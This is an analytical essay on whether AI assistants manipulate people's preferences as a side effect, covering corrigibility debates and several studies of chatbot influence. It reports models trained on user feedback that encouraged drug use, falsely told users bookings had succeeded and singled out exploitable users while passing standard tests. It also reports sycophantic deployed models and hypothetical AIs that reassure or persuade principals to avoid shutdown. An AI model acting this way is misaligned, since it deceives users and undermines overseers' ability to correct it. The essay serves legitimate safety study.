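The reply is weaker when the unrelated reason is itself connected with persuasion. The brochure is easy to copy because the cruise line has already made it persuasive. An assistant that copies it passes on the writers' attempt to influence what the client wants, even though the assistant has no such aim.

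Designers could also make the assistant send the default message unless another one scores higher by, say, half a point. This margin applies to every message equally, so it gives the assistant no incentive to influence her preferences, and it would block the pitch that scores 6.1. But it would also block some small improvements she would have liked, and it wouldn't block a pitch that scored a full point higher for a legitimate reason, such as a longer conversation.

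### The sword and the mace

In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue that an AI can still behave manipulatively even when its score is meant to ignore the preferences it has changed. They criticise a design from an early version of *Agent Incentives*, in which an AI picks social media posts by predicting what a user would have clicked on if their opinions had stayed the same. In the design's causal influence diagram, no path runs through the user's changed opinions to the score.

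One example is a mobile game that sells weapons. The company can increase sales by matching a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the difference in weapons and buys the expensive one. The design is meant to remove this incentive by predicting purchases from how the player ranked the weapons before the match.

Resetting the player's ranking works in some cases. Suppose the stronger opponent carries either a plain longsword or a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Both matches teach the new player that swords are useful, but only the flashy sword distorts the player's ranking. Once the AI resets the ranking to its original value, it predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

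Now replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is also no better than the longsword. Someone who loses to a mace will overrate maces, but will also start to learn how to use one. To score this match, the AI has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned about maces and still ranked the two weapons equally. It has never seen such a player, because the match always changes both things together. Two different rules fit everything it has seen:

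| The player | Prediction from the player's ranking | Prediction from the player's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned about swords, ranks the weapons equally | Buys the longsword | Buys the longsword |
| Has learned about maces, overrates the mace | Buys the mace | Buys the mace |
| Has learned about maces, ranks the weapons equally (never observed) | Buys the longsword | Buys the mace |

Nothing in the data favours the rule based on rankings. If the AI has learned the other rule, it uses the player's knowledge as a proxy for the ranking. It will then predict that the mace match sells a mace even with the ranking reset, and it will arrange that match as it would have under its old objective.

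Armstrong and Gorman expect this problem whenever the two variables have mutual information, meaning that knowing one gives you information about the other. A few unusual cases in the data might not help. For example, if one player is an artist who buys the mace because it looks good, without noticing how powerful the weapons are, the AI might base its treatment of every player on that artist.

The travel assistant could make the same mistake. A pitch gives clients a taste for cruises and also teaches them about cabins and ports. If the assistant has learned that clients who know about cabins book cruises, it may keep pitching cruises even though its calculation treats their preference for walking as unchanged.

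A co-author of *Agent Incentives* agreed in the comments that a variable can still change as a side effect when the AI has no control incentive over it. The paper had by then renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong thought the problem was more dangerous than an ordinary side effect, because the AI can learn to act as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

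Another commenter defended the design with an example. A website suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first suggestion they don't click. They click on a post about cats with a probability of 0.5. They click on a first post about pandas with a probability of only 0.4, but reading it makes them so fond of pandas that they will certainly click on every panda post after it. Five panda posts earn an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, while five cat posts earn

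0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125 ≈ 0.97.

An ordinary click-maximiser therefore shows pandas. An AI that assumes the user's opinions won't change expects only about 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it shows cats. It gets half as many clicks and leaves the user's opinion of pandas unchanged.

This works because the AI in the example correctly predicts what a user with unchanged opinions would do. The same commenter points out that a real service would struggle to make that prediction. It could learn from users who had each seen only one post, but then it couldn't use most of its data.

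Designers could deal with the mace problem by holding the player's knowledge fixed as well as the ranking. Each extra variable they hold fixed removes another proxy but also makes the AI worse at its job. The commenter remarks that if the designers kept doing this, it would be simpler to choose opponents with a random number generator. The problem mainly affects systems that learn their model of people from experience, and needn't arise in a simulation whose designers already know how preferences change.

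### One gentle conversation

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong imagines an ageing billionaire who asks his valet for the family photograph albums to help him decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could influence the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. A fair valet would choose a representative selection. But suppose the billionaire wants to leave the money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could direct him towards animals, health or low administrative costs, and any of these would fit what he already believes.

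Designers could forbid lies, threats and emotional abuse, and Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn to recognise such methods. But an AI that can convince anyone of anything in "a gentle and enjoyable one hour conversation" will never need them. Designers then have to judge the AI by what people end up wanting, which requires knowing what those people truly value. If the AI knew that, Armstrong argues, it might as well pursue those values directly, and corrigibility would add little.

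Armstrong has worked on indifference methods and considers them useful in practice, but he thinks that in theory they can at best turn the manipulation into "a random walk rather than a goal directed process".

A random walk would still be a large improvement. Suppose each of 100 conversations moves someone's views by 1 unit. If every push is in the same direction, they end up 100 units from where they started. If the directions are random and independent, they typically end up about √100 = 10 units away. But if some quirk of the assistant sends 60% of the pushes one way, the average drift is

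100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 20 units,

and it grows in proportion to the number of conversations. After 10,000 conversations, the random walk has gone about 100 units and the quirk has added 2,000.

Christiano replied that the AI's aim is what matters. If asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, he would say no, however pleasant the conversation. He could also ask the AI what it was trying to achieve. If it admitted that it wanted to convince him of something, he could tell it to stop. If it gave a misleading answer, further questions would probably expose an inconsistency unless the AI constructed a web of lies, which would be a much more blatant failure. Armstrong answered that it's trivial to mislead someone with true statements. The valet could truthfully say that it was helping the billionaire write his will as well as he could.

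Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also thought corrigibility depended on motives. The AI is corrigible if it steers the billionaire towards administrative costs because it has noticed that he is frugal, but not if it does so because that makes charities easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, it would tell him which arguments were likely to convince him and ask which of those methods of persuasion he endorsed.

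In a comment on Armstrong's post, Wei Dai described a case that Christiano's questions wouldn't catch. An AI openly tells a user that he ought to consider whether to value X, offers to explain the main arguments for and against, and answers all his questions honestly. But the AI gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument in moral philosophy, and in making the arguments easy to follow, it has also made them very convincing. The user adopts a mistaken value, and no amount of questioning reveals a hidden aim because the AI doesn't have one.

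Wei Dai's case also casts doubt on Christiano's hope that corrigibility has a "basin of attraction", in which a roughly corrigible AI helps people correct its remaining faults. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstraction of how engineers test a design, find problems and fix them. Wei Dai pointed out that if the AI answers to people as they are now, the basin moves whenever the AI changes them. If it answers to people as they were at the start, nothing corrects it once it has convinced them of something false.

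Christiano thought the AI should answer to people as they are now and influence their values in the way they want. People who reflect without any AI also make moral mistakes, and he wasn't trying to prevent all of those. An AI could be as cautious about irreversible decisions as a careful person would be. He also found it plausible that AI will cause less unendorsed change in people's values than changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion have over the last few centuries. Wei Dai expected AI to have a much larger effect than any other change in how people communicate, because most conversations between people would eventually pass through it. Small errors could then accumulate, and if people had only a vague idea of how they wanted their values to develop, the AI's own tendencies would largely determine the result.

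The two of them agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve this problem but disagreed about how urgent it is. Treating it as a separate problem is reasonable as long as people whose preferences have drifted can still correct the AI. But Wei Dai's honest AI might sincerely believe that correcting it would be a mistake, and its clear explanation might persuade them not to.

### Selection by training and by markets

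Developers who keep whichever version of the travel assistant gets the best ratings may select for influence on clients' tastes, even if no version has that aim. Competition can do the same without any developer making the choice. Suppose 99% of clients use an assistant that sends plain facts, and 1% use one that pitches cruises. Average satisfaction is 6 with the first and 9.6 with the second. If satisfied clients recommend their assistant to friends, so that each assistant's yearly growth factor is proportional to its average satisfaction, the ratio of the second assistant's clients to the first's grows by a factor of 1.6 every year. After ten years the second has a little over half the market, even if nobody at either company wanted this or noticed why it was happening.

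Byrnes has a related worry, in which the pressure comes from one of the AI's other goals. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* considers a brain-like AI with two kinds of motive. It wants people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure, which by itself might lead it to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. It also wants approval and takes pride in following social norms, which is supposed to prevent this. Byrnes fears that the AI would reach a similar end more slowly, by shifting the norms "gradually and unintentionally, but inexorably". For example, it might favour actions that bring more pleasure among those that current norms allow, and each choice might make the next one more acceptable, so the AI could follow the norms of the day at every step. Byrnes isn't sure this would happen, but he doesn't want to rely on norms alone to prevent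 it.

Developers can respond by applying the requirement to how the AI is trained and selected, as well as to the finished AI. They could collect ratings from people whom the AI hasn't yet influenced, and stop choosing between versions by how satisfied clients were afterwards. A single company could do this, but competition makes it harder because the company may lose clients to one that doesn't. For Byrnes's case, designers could try holding social norms fixed in the AI's calculations, so that it gains nothing by shifting them. But almost anything a widely used AI does could affect norms, so it could still shift them as a side effect.

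### What training on user feedback produced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used simulated conversations to test selection by training. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without telling it to manipulate anyone. The simulated users were also language models, in most tests Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself.

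Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model encouraged users to take drugs or steal if that was what they wanted to hear. When users asked about a risky choice, it left out the dangers. When a booking tool failed, it told users the booking had succeeded.

In a further test, only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy showed no difference between this model and the original.

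The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the original model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by asking whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Changing what the user wanted was the easiest way for it to avoid a bad rating, much as it was for the invented travel assistant.

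The findings of Williams and colleagues also bear on Christiano's suggestion of asking an AI what it is trying to do. When they had the trained model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't establish what the model was aiming for. But it suggests that training can reward a model for influencing people while the model still describes its motives as benevolent.

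Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what this kind of training selects for but not how much it would have changed real people's preferences. Later evidence comes from products in use. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was "noticeably more sycophantic", as Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) note in *The AI's Poker Face*.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined user feedback on conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain work. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgements with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues also used invented prompts to test a preference model, a program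 that scores answers during training. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes gave riskier answers higher scores. Both results suggest that the pressure Williams and colleagues simulated also exists outside simulations, though neither shows how much it has shaped any released model.

### Six chatbots with no side to take

A direct test of side effects needs an AI that nobody has told to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to talk to one of six leading chatbots. Three-quarters discussed one of 12 policy topics, and the rest chatted about travel as a control. The researchers encouraged people to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and gave it no position to defend. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average.

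Afterwards, 44% of those who had discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on American political questions and 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice, but opinions moved significantly more than in the control group. Chatbots can evidently change opinions without being instructed to persuade, which gives the argument from side effects some empirical support.

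Hewitt and colleagues also asked whether the changes were good, by comparing them with the results of four earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative sample of people read balanced material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts. Across the 65 proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction after talking to a chatbot as they had after deliberating, a pattern that did not appear in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues take this as evidence that the influence was broadly beneficial, though they acknowledge that a chatbot could produce the same shifts by different means.

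The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, but didn't shrink after the chatbot conversations. Opinions also became slightly more spread out, although the difference from the control group wasn't statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may agree with users more than political opponents would, but didn't test this.

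These results don't look like Armstrong's random walk, because independent random pushes would leave average opinions roughly where they were. The six chatbots also didn't differ significantly overall in how they changed people's views. If they share a mistaken tendency, people won't escape it by switching to a competitor. So far, the shared direction looks more like the effect of information than of manipulation. But the comparison covers only topics that have deliberative polls, and only views measured straight after a single conversation.

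Six of the study's 12 topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave, including how human they should seem and how flexible their answers should be. People's opinions on these topics are the closest the study comes to a principal's opinions about an AI, and they shifted more than opinions on the political questions. People may simply have had weaker views about chatbots to begin with.

### A default that leans one way

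Frantzi and colleagues tested whether a single model leaned to one side. They asked 616 people in the UK to rate, on an 11-point scale, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then had a spoken conversation with GPT-4o that lasted about ten minutes on average. Some spoke to a version told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, some to one told to maintain that it had gone too far, and some to one with no assigned position. A control group recorded their own opinions without talking to an AI.

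Both assigned positions moved people in the expected direction, but the pro-feminist one moved them further. The version with no assigned position also moved people towards feminism. Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to tendencies the model acquired in training. The result supports the argument that an AI can influence people systematically without aiming to. But it doesn't test Armstrong and Gorman's mechanism, because GPT-4o wasn't working with a score that held anyone's opinions fixed.

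They also found that the model flattered users or avoided challenging them in nearly every conversation. This affected how people felt about the conversation but wasn't associated with how much their opinions changed. Removing only the flattery might therefore leave most of the influence in place. User ratings might not reveal this influence, because they could mainly reflect how pleasant the conversation was.

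### Eight weeks of hints

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave their assistant a persuasive aim, so their experiment doesn't measure the influence an AI has without aiming to. It is a useful contrast because it shows how little people's views change in ordinary use even when an AI is trying to change them.

Researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Other participants used an ordinary version for those eight weeks and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly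 argued against their view. That moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The hints had little effect partly because there were few of them. After five weeks, only a third of participants had seen one. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, but 40% still never saw a hint. Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who did, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations per person (0.034 ÷ 0.6). Passing remarks in everyday use don't seem to influence people much, which modestly supports the stability assumption.

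It is also evidence against the idea that current AI can lead anyone to any view, though weaker evidence, because the single open conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks of hints, and more capable AI may be more persuasive. In an earlier test on the same platform, Velez and colleagues asked people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 0.10 remained three weeks later. If training made a chatbot favour social media, the effect might well be similar, as long as people raised the subject themselves.

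The people who oversee an AI have many reasons to ask it about itself, including its mistakes, its plans and whether its latest changes are safe. Voters' views of basic income were protected because the subject rarely came up, but overseers' views of the AI would have much less of this protection.

### Real conversations

People also often ask an assistant directly what to think about their own lives. Sharma and colleagues used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They found that 0.076% of the conversations had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs about reality. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% in software development.

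The AI seldom invented a false belief. More often, users stated one and asked the AI to agree, and it agreed emphatically. Many users also asked for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was abusive or whether they were in the wrong, and accepted the answer. In these conversations, the AI more often moved people further in a direction they were already going than in a new one, which is the case the argument from side effects usually assumes.

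Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or cancelling subscriptions. In 0.018%, users had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message the AI had written and then regretting it because it didn't sound like them. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of these users would have formed the same beliefs or taken the same actions without the AI.

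Changes in what people value for its own sake are much harder to find. The questions about policy and basic income measured opinions, and someone can change their mind about a tax without changing what they ultimately care about. The question about feminism is closer to a person's values, but the answer also depends on what they believe about the world. Sharma and colleagues came closest to measuring a change in values. They searched for users whose value judgements had become inauthentic and detected none. But their method relied on users recognising the harm and saying so in the same conversation, so it would have missed anyone like Bob, who was happy with the conspiracy theories once the AI had converted him.

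## The objection that explaining something requires caring what people conclude

Byrnes, a safety researcher at Astera who focuses on the algorithms of the brain, rejects the proposal. He thinks an AI that doesn't care what its listeners come to believe will explain difficult things badly, and that people will need those explanations. His argument is about AI that would learn and plan in a way similar to the brain. The evidence on accidental influence might instead suggest that an AI should care even less about its effect on people.

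He would rather have an AI like a "disagreeable nerd", who wants you to understand, notices where you are confused and keeps looking for a clearer explanation. Suppose an AI finds a subtle flaw in the test its principal uses to decide whether new versions are safe. It explains the flaw, and the principal repeats it back slightly wrong. An AI that doesn't care what the principal believes can stop there, since it has delivered the information. The nerd works out which assumption caused the mistake and tries a worked example. If each attempt has a 30% chance of getting the point across, 70% of principals still trust the faulty test after one attempt, but only about 17% (0.7⁵) do after five.

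The argument in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* takes up only a couple of paragraphs, but it has four premises:

1. The most important use of advanced AI is to work out important truths about the world and explain them to people.
2. An AI can't explain something new and unintuitive unless it cares whether people understand, because it has to notice their confusion and plan how to clear it up.
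3. This planning aims at what people believe.
4. Beliefs and desires are entangled, so the planning also bears on what people end up wanting.

If all four are true, an AI that doesn't optimise for anything connected with people's final preferences can't do the job they most need it for.

### How good are the premises?

Byrnes is thinking mainly about how to make still more powerful AI safe. People who think AI will matter most for medicine or energy may doubt premise 1. One commenter suggested avoiding the problem by asking AI for tools, such as a kit of well-understood parts for building tiny machines, and letting people decide what to make. In the commenter's view, the dilemma arises only when people hand over part of their decision-making. But somebody would still have to understand the parts to use them safely.

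For corrigibility, we need only the weaker premise that an AI must be able to explain itself for correction to be useful, whether or not explanation is its most important job. A principal who can't follow what an AI is doing can still switch it off, but won't know when to. In the faulty test example, the principal would approve a dangerous version even though nobody had interfered with the off switch.

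Premise 2 is less secure. A textbook can explain things well without caring about anybody, because its author cared and probably rewrote the confusing chapters after watching students struggle with them. An AI might likewise explain well because it learned from people who cared. It could ask whether an example helped and offer another just because good teachers do that. Today's language models learn a great deal from human writing, and Byrnes argued in a July 2026 post that imitation still supplies most of their ability. But his premise here covers only brain-like AI, not language models, and it concerns explaining things that nobody has yet explained, so there are no good teachers of the subject to copy.

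Developers could also reward an AI for explanations that help people do better on a test. The AI might then explain well out of habit, without planning how to affect the listener. But the training process would still be optimising explanations for their effect on people's beliefs.

Byrnes has a more general reason for thinking that caring matters. He has noticed that people who accomplish difficult things usually want the result itself, and don't just see the work as part of being a good person. Many climate activists think of activism as virtuous, but he suspects that the ones who make a difference are thinking directly about climate change and how to stop it. He expects the same of an AI, so he doubts that one could teach well by having the virtues of a good teacher without wanting the pupil to learn. He describes this as a lightly held opinion.

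Premise 3 is hard to deny. If the principal were certain to understand the flaw anyway, the nerd would have no reason to prepare a worked example. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test, it therefore intends to affect what the principal believes.

The argument is most open to challenge at the step to premise 4. Suppose the travel assistant tells its client about the landslide and keeps explaining until she understands that most of the paths are closed. It foresees that she may switch to the cruise. But if her choice of holiday were already fixed, it would explain the landslide just as carefully, because it wants her to know what she will find there. It intends to change her belief and only foresees the change in her choice. The proposal allows foreseen changes, so an AI can aim to change beliefs without violating it. Byrnes partly concedes this when he writes that the optimisation is "nominally"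 about beliefs.

Still, the entanglement creates two difficulties. First, an AI may not learn the difference between seeking understanding and seeking agreement. If nearly everyone who understood an explanation during training also agreed with it, rewarding understanding and rewarding agreement would have produced almost the same scores, and the AI could have learned to seek either, which is the same problem as with the sword and the mace. Second, some beliefs almost completely determine what a person wants. An AI can't convince its principal that a shutdown would be a disaster without weakening their wish to shut it down.

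In a comment on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, one reader proposed different rules for predictions and preferences. An AI helping someone predict the results of a plan need only be honest about what it expects, but it should ask before changing their preferences. The reader might well let an AI make salad taste better to him than burgers do now, but he would want to be asked. This proposal works for the holiday and landslide examples but, like Harms's distinction between values and plans, it gives less protection to a principal deciding about a shutdown.

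### Understanding without agreement

Another commenter suggested that the AI could try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments it has found, without trying to affect what they conclude. If it discovered a powerful argument that some AI system was dangerous, it would make sure that people understood it. If they still dismissed the argument because of a prior belief or bias, the AI wouldn't try to get around either.

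In practice, the difference is when the AI stops explaining. Suppose the principal can describe the flaw in the safety test, say which versions the test would wrongly approve, and give the best reason for thinking the flaw doesn't matter. The principal then decides to keep using the test. An AI that wanted the principal to understand would stop there, while one that wanted agreement would keep arguing, perhaps with a more frightening example.

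This keeps most of what Byrnes wants from the nerd, who still notices confusion and plans how to remove it. It also answers premise 4 fairly directly, because the AI cares whether people understand the argument but not what they do about it. But it depends on being able to tell when someone has understood and still disagrees. This rarely happens with a short mathematical proof. Someone who follows every step and rejects the conclusion has probably missed something, and a good teacher would look for it. With a forecast or a judgement about risk, people often understand each other and still disagree.

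Many cases fall in between. Suppose the principal dismisses the AI's warning because its last three warnings were false alarms. The AI could regard this as a bias and leave it alone, or as a confusion and explain why this warning is different. The false alarms could also be a good reason to dismiss the warning. The more things an AI counts as confusion, the closer its goal comes to getting the principal to agree with it.

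The AI also chooses what to explain. It could help people fully understand ten arguments for a conclusion and never mention the two against it. The commenter's wording would rule this out, because it covers all the evidence and arguments the AI has discovered. But nobody can absorb everything a capable AI knows, so the AI has to select, and each selection will make some conclusions more likely than others.

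An AI that cares about understanding has a further problem that an indifferent one doesn't. It has a reason to finish the explanation. Say that a principal who fully understands is worth 10 to the AI and one who half understands is worth 5, and that there is a 40% chance that the principal will switch it off halfway through. The AI expects

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.

If a reassuring remark would prevent the shutdown and lower the value of the explanation by 0.5, the AI expects a value of 9.5 and makes the remark. The newspaper's agent had the same incentive, with subscribers in place of teaching. The designers would have to remove this incentive using one of the methods already described, such as giving the AI no credit for any understanding it could produce only by staying on.

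A commenter proposed checking which goal an AI has by looking at whether the outcome depends on the listener. If an AI is manipulating people into wanting a future full of pink ponies, we can predict that they will all end up wanting pink ponies, including the ones who hate horses. The AI may need a detailed model of each person to do this, but we don't need one to predict the result. If the AI is giving counsel, we have to know what a person is like to predict what they will end up wanting.

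This test resembles Flint's definition of an optimising system, which reaches the same target from many starting points. Teaching is a problem for the test, because a good maths teacher also brings a whole class to the same answer. The commenter accepted that intelligent people given helpful advice ought sometimes to converge. The test probably works better on choices than on facts. Every client should learn that the landslide has closed the paths, but one might then book the cruise, another choose different mountains, and a third stay at home. If they all booked the cruise, it would be worth finding out why.

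The commenter also argued that you can't recognise manipulation from the words alone. Suppose an AI advises you to play a slot machine because a fault makes it pay out extra jackpots. With the same machine and the same advice, the AI is counselling you if it thinks playing is a good idea, but manipulating you if it knows you will run out of money before the jackpot comes.

### Influence on request

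Another reply is to keep the rule against optimising for people's beliefs but add exceptions. A commenter thought this was the most promising approach, and suggested that the exceptions should depend on the situation and often be myopic, meaning that the AI doesn't consider what people will do with their new beliefs.

Early on, an AI could help AI companies understand the risks and write a model spec, the document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. The commenter would be stricter about the spec, because an AI that helps write the rules for AI has an obvious opportunity to steer them. It should explain the considerations people ask about, without choosing its explanations for their effect on the final document. Later, when people are reflecting on what they want in the long run, it might be allowed to advise only on some questions of fact, and again only myopically.

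The commenter agreed with Byrnes that this would lower quality somewhat, but thought that answering people's questions well would do a huge amount of good by itself. The AI could sometimes go further and act on the expected consequences of people's beliefs, as long as it did so openly, without much optimisation, and preferably with arguments a human could follow. If it thought the default reading of a rule might lead to a worse document, it should leave a note saying so rather than quietly frame the discussion so that people arrive at a different rule.

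The note differs from a slanted discussion because its readers know that the AI is trying to change their minds and what about, so they can weigh the argument, ask somebody else or ignore it. The phrase "without much optimisation" also matters, because an open argument can still be unfairly effective. An AI that tries a thousand drafts on a model of the reader and sends the most convincing one is optimising far more than an AI that sends its first draft, even if both drafts are signed and accurate.

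It is less clear how short-sighted an explainer can be and still teach well. Teaching often has to begin with something that seems pointless at the time. Suppose an AI has three conversations in which to explain the flaw in the safety test. If it starts with a dull piece of statistics, the principal's understanding after each conversation is 1, 5 and 9. If it starts with an appealing analogy, the levels are 4, 5 and 5. An AI scored on each conversation separately will choose the analogy. An overseer who knew the subject could give the AI credit for the statistics in advance, as in MONA, but people need the AI's explanation because nobody knows the subject yet.

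Designers could score the whole course of explanation and give no credit for anything after it. The AI would then teach the statistics and still gain nothing from what the principal did next. But a longer course also gives the AI more opportunity to persuade, and an AI limited to requested topics would again leave out the landslide, which no client would think to ask about. Permission to volunteer information openly seems to help more here than the myopia does.

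The commenter still worried that an AI's goals could wear down these rules, as Byrnes fears they would wear down social norms.

### Letting people set the standard

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, suggested in a comment telling an AI not to manipulate people and to report borderline cases. He thinks people who decided for themselves what counts as manipulation might not get the future they would most want by some ideal standard, but they could get one they like very much.

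This reply to the argument from explanation has an advantage over indifference. The AI can care as much as it likes about whether its listener understands, and try as many examples as it takes, as long as it stays within limits the listener has set. A principal could tell the nerd to keep correcting mistakes about the safety test but never to mention the principal's children to make a point.

Herd thinks it matters which kind of AI receives the instruction. If developers train an AI to pursue good outcomes, they have to hope that training made its wish not to manipulate people stronger than its other wishes, perhaps than all of them combined. An AI that mainly wants to follow instructions only needs to be told not to manipulate people. He said that supposing it would then find a way around its own standard sounds like supposing that a superintelligence can fool itself.

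His critic's main objection was that people can be manipulated without noticing it. Suppose an AI talks to you in whatever way produces the most pink ponies, but never does anything that you, in the conversation, would call manipulation. Looking at this from outside, you would expect the AI to manipulate you severely, even though you would notice nothing wrong while talking to it. The critic thought people are complicated enough that an AI which understood them could nudge them in all sorts of ways, and that this would be hard to fix.

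Herd accepted some of this. He thought that if an honest AI can talk you into ponies without breaking your rules, ponies are probably among the many futures you would like. He applied the same reasoning to hedonium, an imagined material arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If an honest and corrigible AI talks you into a universe of hedonium, you seem to like hedonium a lot. This is hard to reconcile with the view that people should judge an attempt to influence them by what they thought beforehand. Most people would now be horrified by a universe of hedonium, and they worry about being persuaded to like it.

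The critic also doubted that honest answers would give enough warning. An AI could choose its plans partly for how they would sound if anybody asked. It might settle on a mild habit of praising ponies because a truthful description of it would alarm no one. It could also arrange for a less suspicious person to ask. Even if one user heard the answer and switched the AI off, another user might make the opposite choice a few days later.

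The ponies stand for a more realistic desire, which is for positive feedback. The critic expects that developers who use current methods to train an AI to follow instructions will also give it some of this desire. Such an AI would have a standing reason to please whoever rates it, as well as a wish to obey them. Charlie Steiner raised a different question under Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), asking whether people could simply tell such an AI to go and do the right thing without further instructions. If they did, they would give up the regular questions and vetoes that Herd's reply relies on.

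Consent has similar limits. One commenter argued that manipulation becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching when people consent to it. Another answered that quite a few people who agree to coaching or therapy later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. When you consent in this way, you predict that your future self will find the changes beneficial, based on what you know of the other person's character and ability. Your consent doesn't make whatever they then do helpful, and your prediction would be poor for an AI that nobody understands very well.

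### The sincere believer

The discussion so far has assumed that the disagreeable nerd is right. A commenter asked what distinguishes the nerd from someone of the same type who believes in a conspiracy theory or a false religion. Both mean well, notice where you are confused, and keep thinking of better ways to correct you. Being either one feels the same from the inside, so an AI couldn't tell which it was by examining its motives.

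The commenter thought that how much persuasion people will accept also depends on the listener's attitude and on the stakes. It seems worse to press an unwelcome fact on someone who has asked you to stop. But if the consequences of the listener carrying on are bad enough, we think it reasonable to try very hard to convince them, even if they don't want to hear it and we aren't completely sure. Neither factor helps much with the sincere believer, who usually thinks the stakes are enormous, as would an AI that wrongly believed its shutdown would lead to a catastrophe.

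Aiming at understanding gives some protection, because people who follow an argument may spot its flaws. Suppose an AI reaches 100 surprising conclusions, 10 of them false. If it aims at agreement and persuades people 95% of the time whether or not a conclusion is true, then 10% of what they come to believe is false, and their agreement is no evidence that a conclusion is true. If it aims only at understanding, people might reject 10% of the true conclusions and 60% of the false ones. They would then accept 81 true conclusions and 4 false ones, so just under 5% of what they believed would be false.

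The advantage depends on how good people are at catching mistakes. If they catch only 15% of the false conclusions, they accept 8.5 of them alongside the 81 true ones, and about 9.5% of what they believe is false, hardly better than before. People may be this bad at catching mistakes about AI alignment, the subject Byrnes cares about most. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) points out that experts constantly disagree with one another, so incorrect plans must already be convincing some of them.

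He uses this against a different design, an AI that wants people to be pleased with its answers. If people asked it for a plan to make superintelligence safe, it would at best try to please and convince them, without being scrupulous about whether the plan was correct. If it cared about their being pleased in the long run, he expects worse, such as an attempt to take over and brainwash them. So an AI that cares about the wrong thing in its listeners may be more dangerous than one that cares about nothing. The example of the sincere believer suggests that caring about the right thing isn't enough either, unless the AI also wants people to find the flaws in what it tells them. A nerd who wanted that would explain the best objections as patiently as the argument, and would be glad to be proved wrong.

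### Can indifference be manipulative?

Some philosophers would go further than Byrnes and say that indifference can itself make influence manipulative. In *(Online) Manipulation* (2021), Michael Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. Roughly, you manipulate someone if you aim to get them to do, think or feel something and don't care whether your method shows them any reasons for it. On this account, a campaign manager who chooses between two slogans purely by which wins more votes is manipulating voters. That holds even if the winning slogan is true and gives voters a good reason, because the manager would have chosen it even if it didn't.

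The travel assistant that sends the cruise pitch because it can copy a brochure is careless in this way. It gains nothing from changing what the client wants, and it doesn't care whether the brochure shows her any reason to take a cruise. On Klenk's account, it manipulates her if it also has an aim for her, such as getting her to keep reading or to book something. If it has no aim for her, it is careless without manipulating her. A useful AI would rarely lack such an aim, because it is nearly always trying to get the user to do something, if only to answer a question or rate a reply.

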